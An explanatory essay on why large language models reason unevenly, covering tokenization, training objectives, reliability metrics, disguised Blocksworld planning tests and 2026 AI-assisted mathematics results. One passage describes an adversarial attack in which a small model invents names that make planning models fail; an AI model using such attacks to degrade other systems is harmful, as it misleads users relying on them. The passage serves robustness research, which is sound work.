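# Brittle reasoning and training-data bias in large language models

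## How language models learn from text, and what brittleness and bias mean

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, using patterns in a very large body of existing writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and their abilities are uneven. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, as Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Three days after that, on November 24, Google DeepMind released a test of easy questions, described by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues in *Humanity's First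 Exam* (2026). One question, about a picture of coffee mugs, is how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and a model passes a group if it answers all four correctly on each of four attempts. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, passed 73.7% of the groups, according to Faisal in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (2026).

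Researchers call this unevenness "jagged intelligence". It might come partly from what a model receives as input and what its training rewards.

### From tokens to reasoning models

A model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. One common way to choose the tokens starts with single characters, merges the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, adds the result to the vocabulary, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Frequent words end up as one token and rarer ones as several, so "tokenizer" may become "token" and "izer". Each token has a number, and the model receives only the numbers, so its input does not include the spelling of "token". Partly for this reason, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), lists tokenization among the likely causes of models'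 trouble with counting and with operations on single letters.

Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying such probabilities gives the probability of a whole text. For a text of n tokens,

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

where P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) stands for the probability of the third token given the first two. The equation is an identity of probability theory and holds for any sequence at all; the model supplies an estimate of each factor. If it gives "the" a probability of 0.05 at the start of a text, "cat" 0.01 after "the", and "sat" 0.1 after "the cat", then "the cat sat" has a probability of 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.00005.

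In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the developer runs the model over an enormous amount of text and compares its prediction at each position with the token that actually follows. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that token slightly more probable. The procedure minimises the sum of −log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t. Suppose a phrase occurs 100 times in the training text, followed by the word A 90 times and the word B 10 times, and nothing earlier in the text helps to tell the cases apart. The sum is then smallest when the model gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1. Pretraining therefore pushes the model to match the frequencies in the text, whether A is true, false or just customary.

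A model trained this way can learn more than word frequencies. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, uses the 15 puzzle as a small example. In this puzzle, a player slides numbered tiles around a grid to put them in order. Bhatia writes each solved puzzle as a sentence in a language of 17 symbols: one for each tile, one for the empty square and a full stop. The first 16 symbols of a sentence record the starting board, the later ones record which tile moves at each step, and the full stop marks the solution. A model that predicts the next symbol after the starting board is therefore choosing a move. If it did this reliably for any scrambled board, it would arguably have learned to solve the puzzle, although it was trained only to predict the next symbol. The same training objective can therefore reward a general method as much as a habit that works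 only in some cases, when both predict the text equally well.

A pretrained model continues text. If it is given a question, it may well produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. In post-training, developers train it further to answer, using examples of good responses, people's ratings of responses (usually through a second model that predicts which response people would prefer), or problems whose answers a program can check.

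Models do better on many problems when they write out a chain of thought, the intermediate text that comes before the final answer. Each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so the model can use a subtotal from the second line in the third and does not have to produce the result of a long calculation in a single prediction. Developers train reasoning models, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the kinds of attempt that earned a reward more probable. OpenAI released o1, an early reasoning model, in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, whose weights anyone can download, in January 2025.

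### Brittleness, perturbation and contamination

Consider a problem from primary school and two variants of it.

> *Original*: Maya has 3 boxes with 4 pencils in each. Maya gives 5 pencils to a friend. How many pencils does Maya have left?
>
> *Changed name*: Tomasz has 3 boxes with 4 pencils in each. Tomasz gives 5 pencils to a friend. How many pencils does Tomasz have left?
>
> *Irrelevant fact*: Maya has 3 boxes with 4 pencils in each. Two of the pencils are shorter than the rest. Maya gives 5 pencils to a friend. How many pencils does Maya have left?

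The answer to all three versions is 7. A model is brittle if it fails on a problem that differs only slightly, or irrelevantly, from one it solves. An example is a model that answers 7 to the original but subtracts the two short pencils in the last version and answers 5. A model that gets all three versions wrong is not brittle, because it cannot do the sum.

Each variant is a perturbation, a deliberate change that a researcher makes to see whether the answer changes when it shouldn't. Other perturbations should change the answer. If the friend gives Maya 5 pencils, the answer becomes 17, and a model that still answers 7 has failed to account for the change. Song and colleagues collect many examples of both kinds. Researchers have reordered the options in multiple-choice questions, renamed the variables in programming tasks, and drawn new numbers for word problems. Unlike new names, new numbers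 can make the arithmetic harder, as with 37 boxes of 48 pencils, so a lower score may reflect weak multiplication and tell us little about brittleness.

Perturbations also help expose contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in the training data. If the pencil problem and its solution are on a web page used in pretraining, a model can produce the 7 without doing any arithmetic. If 40 of a test's 100 questions leaked, and the model answers all 40 from memory but only half of the other 60, it scores 70% even though its accuracy on unfamiliar questions is 50%. A reworded question is less likely to have an exact copy in the training data, so a lower score after rewording is a warning sign. It isn't proof, because an uncontaminated model can be brittle too. Test designers have therefore turned to questions they keep private or replace regularly.

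### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

In normal use, a program draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. Suppose each attempt is independent and has probability p of being right. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is right, which is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Pass^k is the probability that all k are right, which is pᵏ. With p = 0.9 and four attempts, pass@4 is 0.9999, but pass^4 is about 0.66 because about a third of such sets of four include at least one wrong answer.

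Averaged over a whole test, the two measures together can distinguish models that have the same accuracy. One model might have an even chance of answering each question correctly, while another is always right on half of the questions and always wrong on the rest. Both have an accuracy of 50%, but the first has a pass@4 of 94% and a pass^4 of 6%, while the second has 50% on both. The first model can answer every question, but none of them reliably. The second has fixed gaps, which a user can learn and work around.

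The right measure depends on whether anything catches the wrong answers. A mathematician with a proof checker can let a model fail a thousand times and keep the one attempt that passes, so pass@k suits that work. Someone who lets a model file invoices unattended needs every attempt to be right, which is what pass^k measures. This partly explains the contrast between the Riemann proof and the coffee mugs, since a proof has to succeed only once, while a group of questions in the DeepMind test requires 16 right answers out of 16. A model that was right 98% of the time, independently on each attempt, would get 16 in a row only 72% of the time. Claude's 73.7% is therefore not directly comparable to the 90.8% that Faisal gives for human raters, who had a single attempt at each question.

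### Two senses of bias

In statistics, "bias" is a neutral term for a systematic skew, but in everyday speech it means unfair treatment, especially of groups of people. Writers on language models use the word in both senses, sometimes in the same paragraph, and next-token prediction can produce both kinds of bias.

Training text can also be skewed in ways unrelated to social groups. Many researchers, for example, treat a finding as real if it passes an arbitrary threshold and as absent if it just misses, although evidence comes in degrees. Kellogg Insight's *When AI Thinks Too Much Like a Human* describes a study in which Blake McShane, David Gal and Adam Duhachek found that AI models make the same error. They had expected this because models learn from human text and people make this mistake all the time. If scientific papers usually follow a near miss with the words "no effect", a model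 that fits the papers well will give those words a high probability and tend to write them.

Unfair treatment can arise in the same way. Suppose that when a sentence about a nurse in the training text continues with a pronoun, the pronoun is "she" 90 times in 100 and "he" 10 times. Pretraining then leads the model to give "she" a probability of 0.9 when the prompt doesn't indicate the nurse's gender. If the program always picks the most probable token instead of drawing one at random, the model writes "she" every time, so a 90% share in the text becomes 100% in the output. This may not matter much in a short story, but if an employer uses the model to rank applicants for a nursing post, the same association could lead it to place a man below a woman with identical qualifications. This would be social bias, which means treating people differently by group without good reason. The ranking would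 be unfair even if nine in ten nurses were women, because the share of women in the profession is not evidence of how good an individual applicant is.

Some skews in the training text are useful. The phrase "the capital of France is" is usually followed by "Paris", and a model that didn't learn such patterns would be useless. These patterns give the model a prior, which is the probability it assigns to an answer before taking account of the particular question. A prior causes errors when it leads the model to give the usual answer to a question that calls for a different one.

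Some biases in a model's output have sources other than the training text. Song and colleagues trace models' cognitive biases, meaning systematic departures from rational judgement, to two of these sources, architecture and post-training on human ratings. In most language models, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, which favours some orderings of the same information over others whatever the data contain. Post-training on human ratings can strengthen a bias that the raters share. A skewed output is therefore weak evidence of skewed pretraining data unless someone has also checked the data.

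### What counts as a reasoning failure

Song and colleagues define a reasoning failure as a response that departs significantly from "expected logical coherence, contextual relevance, or factual correctness". This definition is broad enough that it seems to include a wrong date in an otherwise sound argument. Because it concerns only outputs, it applies whether or not models reason as people do, a question the survey leaves open.

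The survey sorts failures into three types. Fundamental failures are intrinsic to the design of the models and appear across many tasks. One example is the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often cannot supply "B is A". Application-specific limitations affect a particular domain where people expect competence, such as judging what another person believes. Robustness issues, which include brittleness as defined above, are cases where performance looks adequate but is unstable under minor variations.

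The types overlap because "robustness" describes what an experimenter observes, while "fundamental" is partly a claim about causes, which is much harder to establish. The survey, for example, classes cognitive biases as fundamental failures that then appear as robustness problems. The fundamental label has some support in the case of the reversal curse, since studies in the survey tie the failure to training only from left to right and found that BERT, an older model trained to fill gaps in the middle of sentences, does not show it. For other failures, the label rests largely on experiments with models from 2025 or earlier, and a failure that every model of one generation shares may still disappear in the next.

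Nearly all researchers agree that models fail in these ways. They disagree more about why it happens and what would help. Some hold that models match patterns in text and do not reason, so more training of the same kind will hide the weakness without removing it. Others think that models do reason, though imperfectly, and are brittle because their training is incomplete, so further training will fix the problem. A third group looks first to the training data, and expects models to succeed when the text makes the right answer probable and to fail when it makes a wrong one probable, even on questions that seem easy to people.

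## The view that language models match patterns and do not reason

Three researchers have done much to develop the first of these views. Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a long-standing critic of neural networks. Subbarao Kambhampati, of Arizona State University, works on automated planning. Melanie Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, has studied AI and human thought for four decades and holds the most cautious version of the view. All three grant that models answer hard questions correctly, but they doubt that whatever produces those answers will also work on questions unlike the ones in the training data.

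### What each critic would accept as reasoning

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow logically from each other. Each critic adds a requirement to this description.

Kambhampati wants a system that can establish that its answer is correct. He argues that a language model instead does "approximate retrieval". A database returns a stored record exactly, while a model builds a likely continuation word by word from its training data. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) compares this to the interview question about why manhole covers are round. The first candidates who heard it may have had to think, but a good answer today mostly shows that the candidate has studied lists of interview questions, and a language model has been trained on more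 of these lists than any candidate has read. Such a shortcut can be useful, but Kambhampati doesn't count it as reasoning unless the system can show from first principles that it works.

Kambhampati's position has shifted somewhat since reasoning models appeared. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, wrote that OpenAI's o1 seemed to be an "approximate reasoner", whereas earlier models had been approximate retrievers. He still objects to treating a model's chain of thought as a record of reasoning. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that careful checks mostly find that the written steps don't lead to the answer in any logically interpretable sense.

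Marcus cares most about generalisation. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, he says he has argued since 1998 that neural networks generalise within the range of their training data but tend to break down outside it. He would be satisfied by a system that learns a procedure and then runs it reliably on cases of any size, as a short conventional program does.

Mitchell uses "reasoning" as an umbrella term for deduction, analogy, common sense and more, but says it typically requires abstraction. Someone who can reason about addition can do any sum, not only 23 + 37, and can soon add in other number bases after learning about them. In *The LLM Reasoning Debate Heats Up* (2024), she found the evidence mixed and asked for better experiments. By March 2026 she had taken a firmer view, telling Riley (2026) in the interview *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* that language models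 did not yet have the world models and capacity for analogy needed to handle novel situations. She also calls AI an "alien intelligence". In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she proposes studying it with methods psychologists developed for babies and animals. Her approach allows that a model may have some non-human method that works, a possibility excluded by the slogan "it's only pattern matching".

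### The argument from systematicity

The main argument for the view is older than language models. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". They called this property systematicity. They explained it by saying that thoughts have parts, and that the mind applies rules to the arrangement of the parts, whatever the parts are. A neural network might learn one of the two sentences without the other, so they thought the theory of networks could not explain why people never do. In their view, a network designed to guarantee systematicity would just be a way of building a symbolic system out of neurons.

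Marcus tested this by training a small network to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers, which end in 0. A person who sees a few such examples will copy 1111 correctly, but the network tended to give 1110, because the last digit of the output had always been 0. It fitted all its training examples perfectly but had not learned to copy. A year later, Marcus and colleagues played seven-month-old infants syllables in a pattern such as "ga ti ga" and found that the infants could tell that pattern from a different one, even in new syllables.

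Applied to language models, the argument runs as follows:

1. Whoever grasps a rule can apply it to any content that the rule covers.
2. A language model's success at a task depends on content that is irrelevant to the rule.
3. So the model has not grasped the rule.

The copying network never had to produce a final 1 in training, so finding content outside its training data was easy. This is much harder for a model trained on a large part of the web. Researchers have mostly tried making a familiar problem bigger or replacing its words.

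### Multiplication in "Faith and Fate"

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), which is now mainly of historical interest, Nouha Dziri and colleagues tested language models on increasingly large problems. They treated a multiplication as a graph of small computations. In 6 × 47, for example, multiplying 6 by 7 gives 42, so the last digit is 2 and 4 carries over. Multiplying 6 by 4 gives 24, and adding the carried 4 gives 28, so the answer is 282. Each number in this working is a node, with arrows from the numbers that produced it. Longer factors make the graph wider and deeper, but the rule at each node stays the same.

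Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4, prompted without worked examples, gave the right product for 59% of pairs of three-digit numbers, 4% of pairs of four-digit numbers and none of the pairs of five-digit numbers. They then trained GPT-3, an earlier model, on a very large set of multiplications up to a certain size. It became nearly perfect at those sizes but failed almost completely at larger ones. They also checked, for steps in each test problem, whether the whole calculation leading to that step had appeared in the training data. It had appeared more often where the model was right than where it was wrong. They concluded that the models were matching stored pieces of calculations and had not learned a general procedure.

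Later models do far better. The computer scientist Yuntian Deng reported in September 2024 that o1 multiplied numbers of up to nine digits with decent accuracy, while GPT-4o, which lacked o1's training in long chains of thought, struggled beyond four digits. There are about 8 × 10¹⁷ pairs of nine-digit numbers, so o1 can't have memorized all the products. It may well have recalled pieces such as 6 × 7 = 42, but a child who has learned the times tables does the same and then has to combine the pieces in the right order. A model that can combine stored pieces to solve new and longer problems is therefore multiplying. The critics' point still holds in part, because o1's accuracy fell as the numbers grew, even though the rule did not change.

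### Blocksworld with the words disguised

The planning tests by Kambhampati's group replace the words used to describe a problem. In Blocksworld, a hand moves blocks one at a time between a table and various stacks until they match a goal. It can pick up a block only if the hand is empty and nothing is on top of the block. *PlanBench* (2022), the group's benchmark, is built around such problems and uses a program to check every plan by rule. Mystery Blocksworld keeps the problems but changes the vocabulary, so that taking a block off another becomes "feast" and the empty hand becomes "harmony". The prompt still states every rule in full. The change doesn't affect a conventional planning program, which treats names as arbitrary labels, but a system that relies on what people usually write about picking up and stacking loses that help.

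The early results closely matched what this view predicts. The best standard language model that Valmeekam and colleagues tested solved 62.6% of 600 small plain problems, but none reached 5% on the disguised ones. GPT-4 reached only 10% even when the prompt included a translation back into ordinary Blocksworld terms. Later, o1-preview, an early release of o1, solved 97.8% of the plain problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones, or 37.3% when random strings replaced the words. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports similar results for o1-preview in a second domain, package delivery, with 94% on the plain version and 52% on a disguised version.

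Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set much harder problems in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, which has since been extended to newer models. They wrote new tasks in eight domains, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks, and used random strings as the disguise.

| Model | Blocksworld test | Plain | Disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 600 problems, 3 to 5 blocks | 35% | 0.2% |
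| Llama 3.1 405B | same | 62.6% | 0.8% |
| o1-preview | same | 97.8% | 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45 problems, up to 477 blocks | 42% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | same | 47% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | same | 78% | 87% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | same | 76% | 69% |

The percentages for the two tests are not comparable, but the gap between plain and disguised tasks is informative within each test. Over all 360 tasks in the eight domains, DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer tasks when they were disguised, GPT-5 26% fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro 6% fewer. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 plain tasks and 231 disguised ones, while the best conventional planner solved 234 of each within its time and memory limits.

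A critic could argue that Gemini recognises the disguised domains and retrieves what it knows about them, but this does not seem to explain its good scores. Gemini did often recognise four of the domains, including Blocksworld, from their structure alone. But by the scores that Corrêa and colleagues give, it lost seven tasks in those four domains and seven in the domains it never recognised. If recognition explained the good scores, the loss should have been much larger in the unrecognised domains.

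Deliberately chosen names can lower accuracy more than random ones. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a small language model to invent names that make a planning model fail, and used a solver to confirm that each renamed problem was still solvable. On Blocksworld, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 89% with the original names to 56% with random English words and 33% with the invented names. OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 92% to 44% and 40%. These were strong models in 2025 and the tasks were easy, so critics can fairly say that a small gap on random names does not mean names no longer matter.

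### Does uneven success show that no rule was learned?

People's results are uneven too. A child who understands long multiplication makes more mistakes as the numbers get longer, but nobody concludes that the child doesn't know the rule. Linguists have long distinguished competence, what someone knows, from performance, what they manage on a given occasion. Premise 1 is plausible as a claim about competence, but tests measure performance. The argument therefore needs a reason to think that a model fails because it lacks a rule, rather than because it applies one unreliably.

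The pattern of a model's errors can help show how it produces its answers. Mitchell describes work by Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy that contrasts several possibilities. Flawless use of a rule gives full accuracy everywhere, "noisy reasoning" gives accuracy that falls with the number of steps, and memorisation gives accuracy that depends on how common a task is. GPT-4's multiplication scores allow a rough version of this test. Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes nine single-digit multiplications, and multiplying two four-digit numbers takes sixteen. If we ignore the additions and suppose that each step succeeds independently, GPT-4's 59% accuracy on three-digit products implies about 94% accuracy per step. It should then get about 39% of four-digit products right, but it got 4%. A constant error rate per step doesn't explain such a steep fall. GPT-4 could still have had the rule and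 lost track of longer working, so the scores are evidence against only one simple kind of unreliable reasoning.

The renaming experiments suggest that recent models, at least, have a rule but apply it unreliably. Obadinma and Zhu asked DeepSeek-R1 to work out from context what the invented names stood for. On a simple navigation task it recovered most of the meanings, and it planned well again once the researchers rewrote the problems using its translations. It was somewhat less accurate on Blocksworld. So the model could translate the names and could plan, but often failed to combine the two steps when it wasn't told to. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, renamed a growing share of the terms in the same 40 Blocksworld problems. The success rate of an older model, Qwen 2.5-72B, fell gradually, from 67.5% with none renamed to 47.5% with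 half and 40% with all. The sample is small, but the gradual decline suggests that the model has a procedure that relies on familiar words, rather than one that is simply present or absent.

Critics have replied to the comparison with people. In an essay defending an Apple study in which reasoning models failed on long puzzles, Marcus says that people often fail for lack of memory, which shouldn't be a problem for a computer with gigabytes of it. He adds that we built calculators because people are unreliable, so a machine that makes the same mistakes is no great achievement. Mitchell expects that irrelevant changes to a problem would trip up many people too, but suspects that people can overcome this by deliberating carefully, while models perhaps cannot. Kambhampati judges models against conventional planners, which are unaffected by the disguise.

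Marcus's reply seems right about what we should want from a machine, but a system too unreliable to trust with infrastructure may still reason sometimes. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), Marcus still faults the reliability of language models, while granting that "there is an argument that things are improving". Researchers could test Mitchell's reply by giving people the disguised problems and plenty of time. Kambhampati's standard is clear, but so strict that most human planning would fail it too.

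The view also risks becoming impossible to refute. Kambhampati wrote in 2024 that if extra training on planning problems improved a model's plans, this would only turn planning into retrieval from memory. If every gain from training counts as better retrieval, no score could count as evidence of reasoning. His group used disguised problems to avoid this difficulty, since they make retrieval less useful. For the same reason, the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro count against the strong form of the view, that models never reason, much more than they count against Mitchell's.

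### Hybrids, and what the view predicts

Marcus and Kambhampati therefore favour hybrids, which join a neural network to a symbolic component that follows explicit rules. Marcus hopes for new kinds of network that "play nicer with symbols". Kambhampati would leave the language model as it is and add an external verifier, an arrangement he calls LLM-Modulo. The model proposes a plan, and if the verifier finds faults, it lists them and the model tries again. In *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, published in Communications of the ACM, Kambhampati gives Google's AlphaProof as an example of success. AlphaProof writes mathematical proofs, which a proof checker accepts or rejects.

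How well this works depends on which part of the task is left to the language model. With up to three attempts and feedback from a verifier, DeepSeek-R1 solved 76% of the Blocksworld problems with invented names, up from 33%, though o4-mini barely improved. Obadinma and Zhu also tried a system in which the model first translates the problem into code for a solver. On a task about unlocking a door, R1's success with that system fell from 98% to 3% when the names were invented. Changing the names doesn't affect a solver once it has the right problem, but here the language model still had to write the problem down.

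The strong view predicts that, because models lack general rules, more training of the same kind will cover more cases, but a hard enough search will always find new names or larger sizes that bring the failures back. Only a symbolic component would end this. Those who think training is incomplete expect such searches to find fewer and fewer failures. Those who blame the training data expect the failures to be worst where the wording or the answer is rare, whether or not the system has symbolic parts. The shrinking gap on random names so far supports the view that training is incomplete. Running Obadinma and Zhu's search for harmful names against Gemini 3.1 Pro or a later model would be a harder test.

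## The view that further training removes brittleness

On the second view, enough training of the right kind removes brittleness. Most of the failures that critics publicised have shrunk, including those on long multiplication and disguised Blocksworld. According to Quanta Magazine's essay on AI reasoning, reasoning models reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad shortly after researchers at Apple reported a "complete accuracy collapse" in such models.

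A falling failure rate on a published test is, by itself, weak evidence that further training removes brittleness. Once a weakness is public, developers can train on examples of it, and the test questions may end up in the training data. Supporters of the view therefore need a reason to expect improvement on cases that nobody trained for. Their best reason is the way developers now train reasoning models.

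### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

In this method a program scores the model's answers by rule, so nobody has to rate them. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) gave it its name in *Tülu 3*, and DeepSeek used it to train R1. Training on a single question takes four steps:

1. The model writes several attempts at the question. It draws tokens at random, so the attempts differ.
2. A program checks each attempt, for example by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running code against a set of tests. A correct attempt earns 1 and an incorrect one 0.
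3. The training program compares each reward with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more probable and the worse ones less probable.

A widely used version comes from *DeepSeekMath* by Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024). It gives attempt i an "advantage"

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

where rᵢ is the attempt's reward, m is the mean reward of the group and s is the standard deviation. With eight attempts, the weights then move in the direction that increases

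A₁ log P(attempt 1) + A₂ log P(attempt 2) + … + A₈ log P(attempt 8)

where P is the probability the model gives to the whole attempt. Practical versions also limit how far one update can shift the probabilities. Pretraining increases a similar sum, but there the text comes from people and every token counts equally. Here the model wrote the text itself, and a bad attempt counts negatively.

Suppose the question is "Maya has 37 boxes of 48 pencils and gives away 5 pencils. How many are left?" The answer is 1,771, and two of the eight attempts reach it. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each incorrect one has −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The model will probably never repeat either correct attempt word for word, but the weights that make them more probable also make similar steps more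 probable elsewhere, such as splitting 37 × 48 into 30 × 48 and 7 × 48.

The same formula penalizes rare mistakes heavily. If seven of the eight attempts are correct, each correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.38 and the mistake gets −2.65. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect. A model that errs once in a hundred attempts gets all eight right 92% of the time, so the last few errors may take a long time to remove.

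Training that rewards correct answers can teach a method instead of a phrasing if the problems vary in the right ways. Suppose they differ in their names and numbers, and some include irrelevant facts. A habit of using every number in the question earns the reward on only some problems. Working out which numbers matter earns it on all of them, so training favours that. But if no training problem contains an irrelevant number, both habits earn the same reward, and training doesn't favour either. Supporters can answer that a program can generate millions of such variants with correct answers, though somebody still has to think of the kind of variation first.

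### The mathematics of 2026

New theorems are a better test than old benchmarks, because the training data cannot contain their proofs. OpenAI and Anthropic have published few details of how they trained the models, so nobody can attribute the results to reinforcement learning alone. The results are still relevant to whether trained models can go beyond their training data.

Williams says the run of results began in May 2026, when an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a million-dollar prize. The model took 88 hours, according to *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (Mukunda, 2026).

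OpenAI then tried a model on about 4,000 open problems at once. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 results, of which 63% were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14.

On October 26 the company released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. The proof settles half of another Millennium problem, but the other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge found with Claude, came on November 20.

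djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025. One might suspect that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, since a single strange object can refute a general claim and a fast computer can try many objects. djbinder found no support for this. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, against a quarter of human results over the past decade. The share in OpenAI's October release was also about a fifth, by the count of Leech and colleagues.

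These results are hard to explain as recall. Kambhampati's "approximate retrieval" needs something to retrieve, and no published text contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Lucky guesses filtered by a proof checker don't explain them either, because a checker can only pick out a valid proof after the model has written one. If a proof needed 300 independent steps and the model had an even chance of getting each one right, it would succeed about once in 10⁹⁰ attempts.

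A critic could instead say that the models recombine techniques from their training data, and there is good evidence for this. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick, replacing a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics, which Sauer found in OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to two unrelated problems. The Yang–Mills committee complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind the proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports a remark by the number theorist Filippo Nuccio that the Riemann argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

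But Sauer also repeats a common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. If seeing where an old trick fits a new problem counts as reasoning in a mathematician, it's hard to see why it wouldn't in a model.

These results refute the strong form of the pattern-matching view, that models never reason. The models may still be brittle, since a theorem needs only one successful proof and OpenAI's model produced nothing for roughly nine in ten of the problems it attempted.

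### Marcus's objection

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (November 22, 2026), Marcus calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argues that it may not generalise. Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician with expertise in AI, guided the work over months. He and Claude relied on the proof checker Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over years. These tools work because a computer can verify mathematics, and such verification is much harder to arrange in medicine or business. Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, an amazing achievement that led to little outside chess.

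Marcus is right about the human guidance in this case. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge recalls starting the search in an easier setting, moving it to another where two ideas seemed likely to combine, and getting an essential idea from Claude near the end of the proof.

Other results needed far less help. OpenAI says that one agent working from one prompt produced almost all of the October results, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). In August, Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but found a lesser result about the Riemann zeta function, which Anthropic describes as an unintended by-product. Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and delegated checking to 60 copies of itself. According to Anthropic's account in Scientific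 American, the people overseeing Claude did little more than tell it to "keep going".

The formal library probably matters less than Marcus suggests. Only 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof, so a model can apparently solve research problems without first putting the whole solution into Lean. Alpöge's proof builds directly on mathlib but adds 17 million lines. That figure overstates the new mathematics, since Alpöge has admitted to padding the length for fun. Marcus also cites the figure of 250,000 pages for a written version as evidence of inelegance, but that figure was a joke too. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the true length as about 60,000 pages, which is still inelegant.

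The point about checkable answers is much harder to dismiss. Mukunda also makes it, writing that AI has transformed coding, mathematics and weather forecasting, where data are plentiful, feedback is fast and answers are clearly right or wrong. A cancer treatment, by contrast, may need years of trials before anyone knows whether it worked. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, who takes the Riemann proof as a warning of dangerous AI, expects the methods to generalise only to "anything you can definitely test" (post quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). He finds that category alarmingly large because it includes improving AI itself. So the disagreement is partly about how much useful work can be tested, and partly about whether skill gained on testable work carries over to the rest.

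### Paid work without a formal checker

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) is relevant to the second question. It contains 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including animation, architecture, product design and data analysis. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and has to deliver finished work. Human evaluators then judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good as the professional's version, a judgment no program could make about work such as an animated advertisement.

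In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Many of the failures were crude, such as files that wouldn't open and videos that stopped short. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported success rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

A sixteenfold rise in a year on work that people grade using their own judgement would be very surprising if progress depended on a formal checker to judge the work. Deep Blue's successors never made similar gains outside chess.

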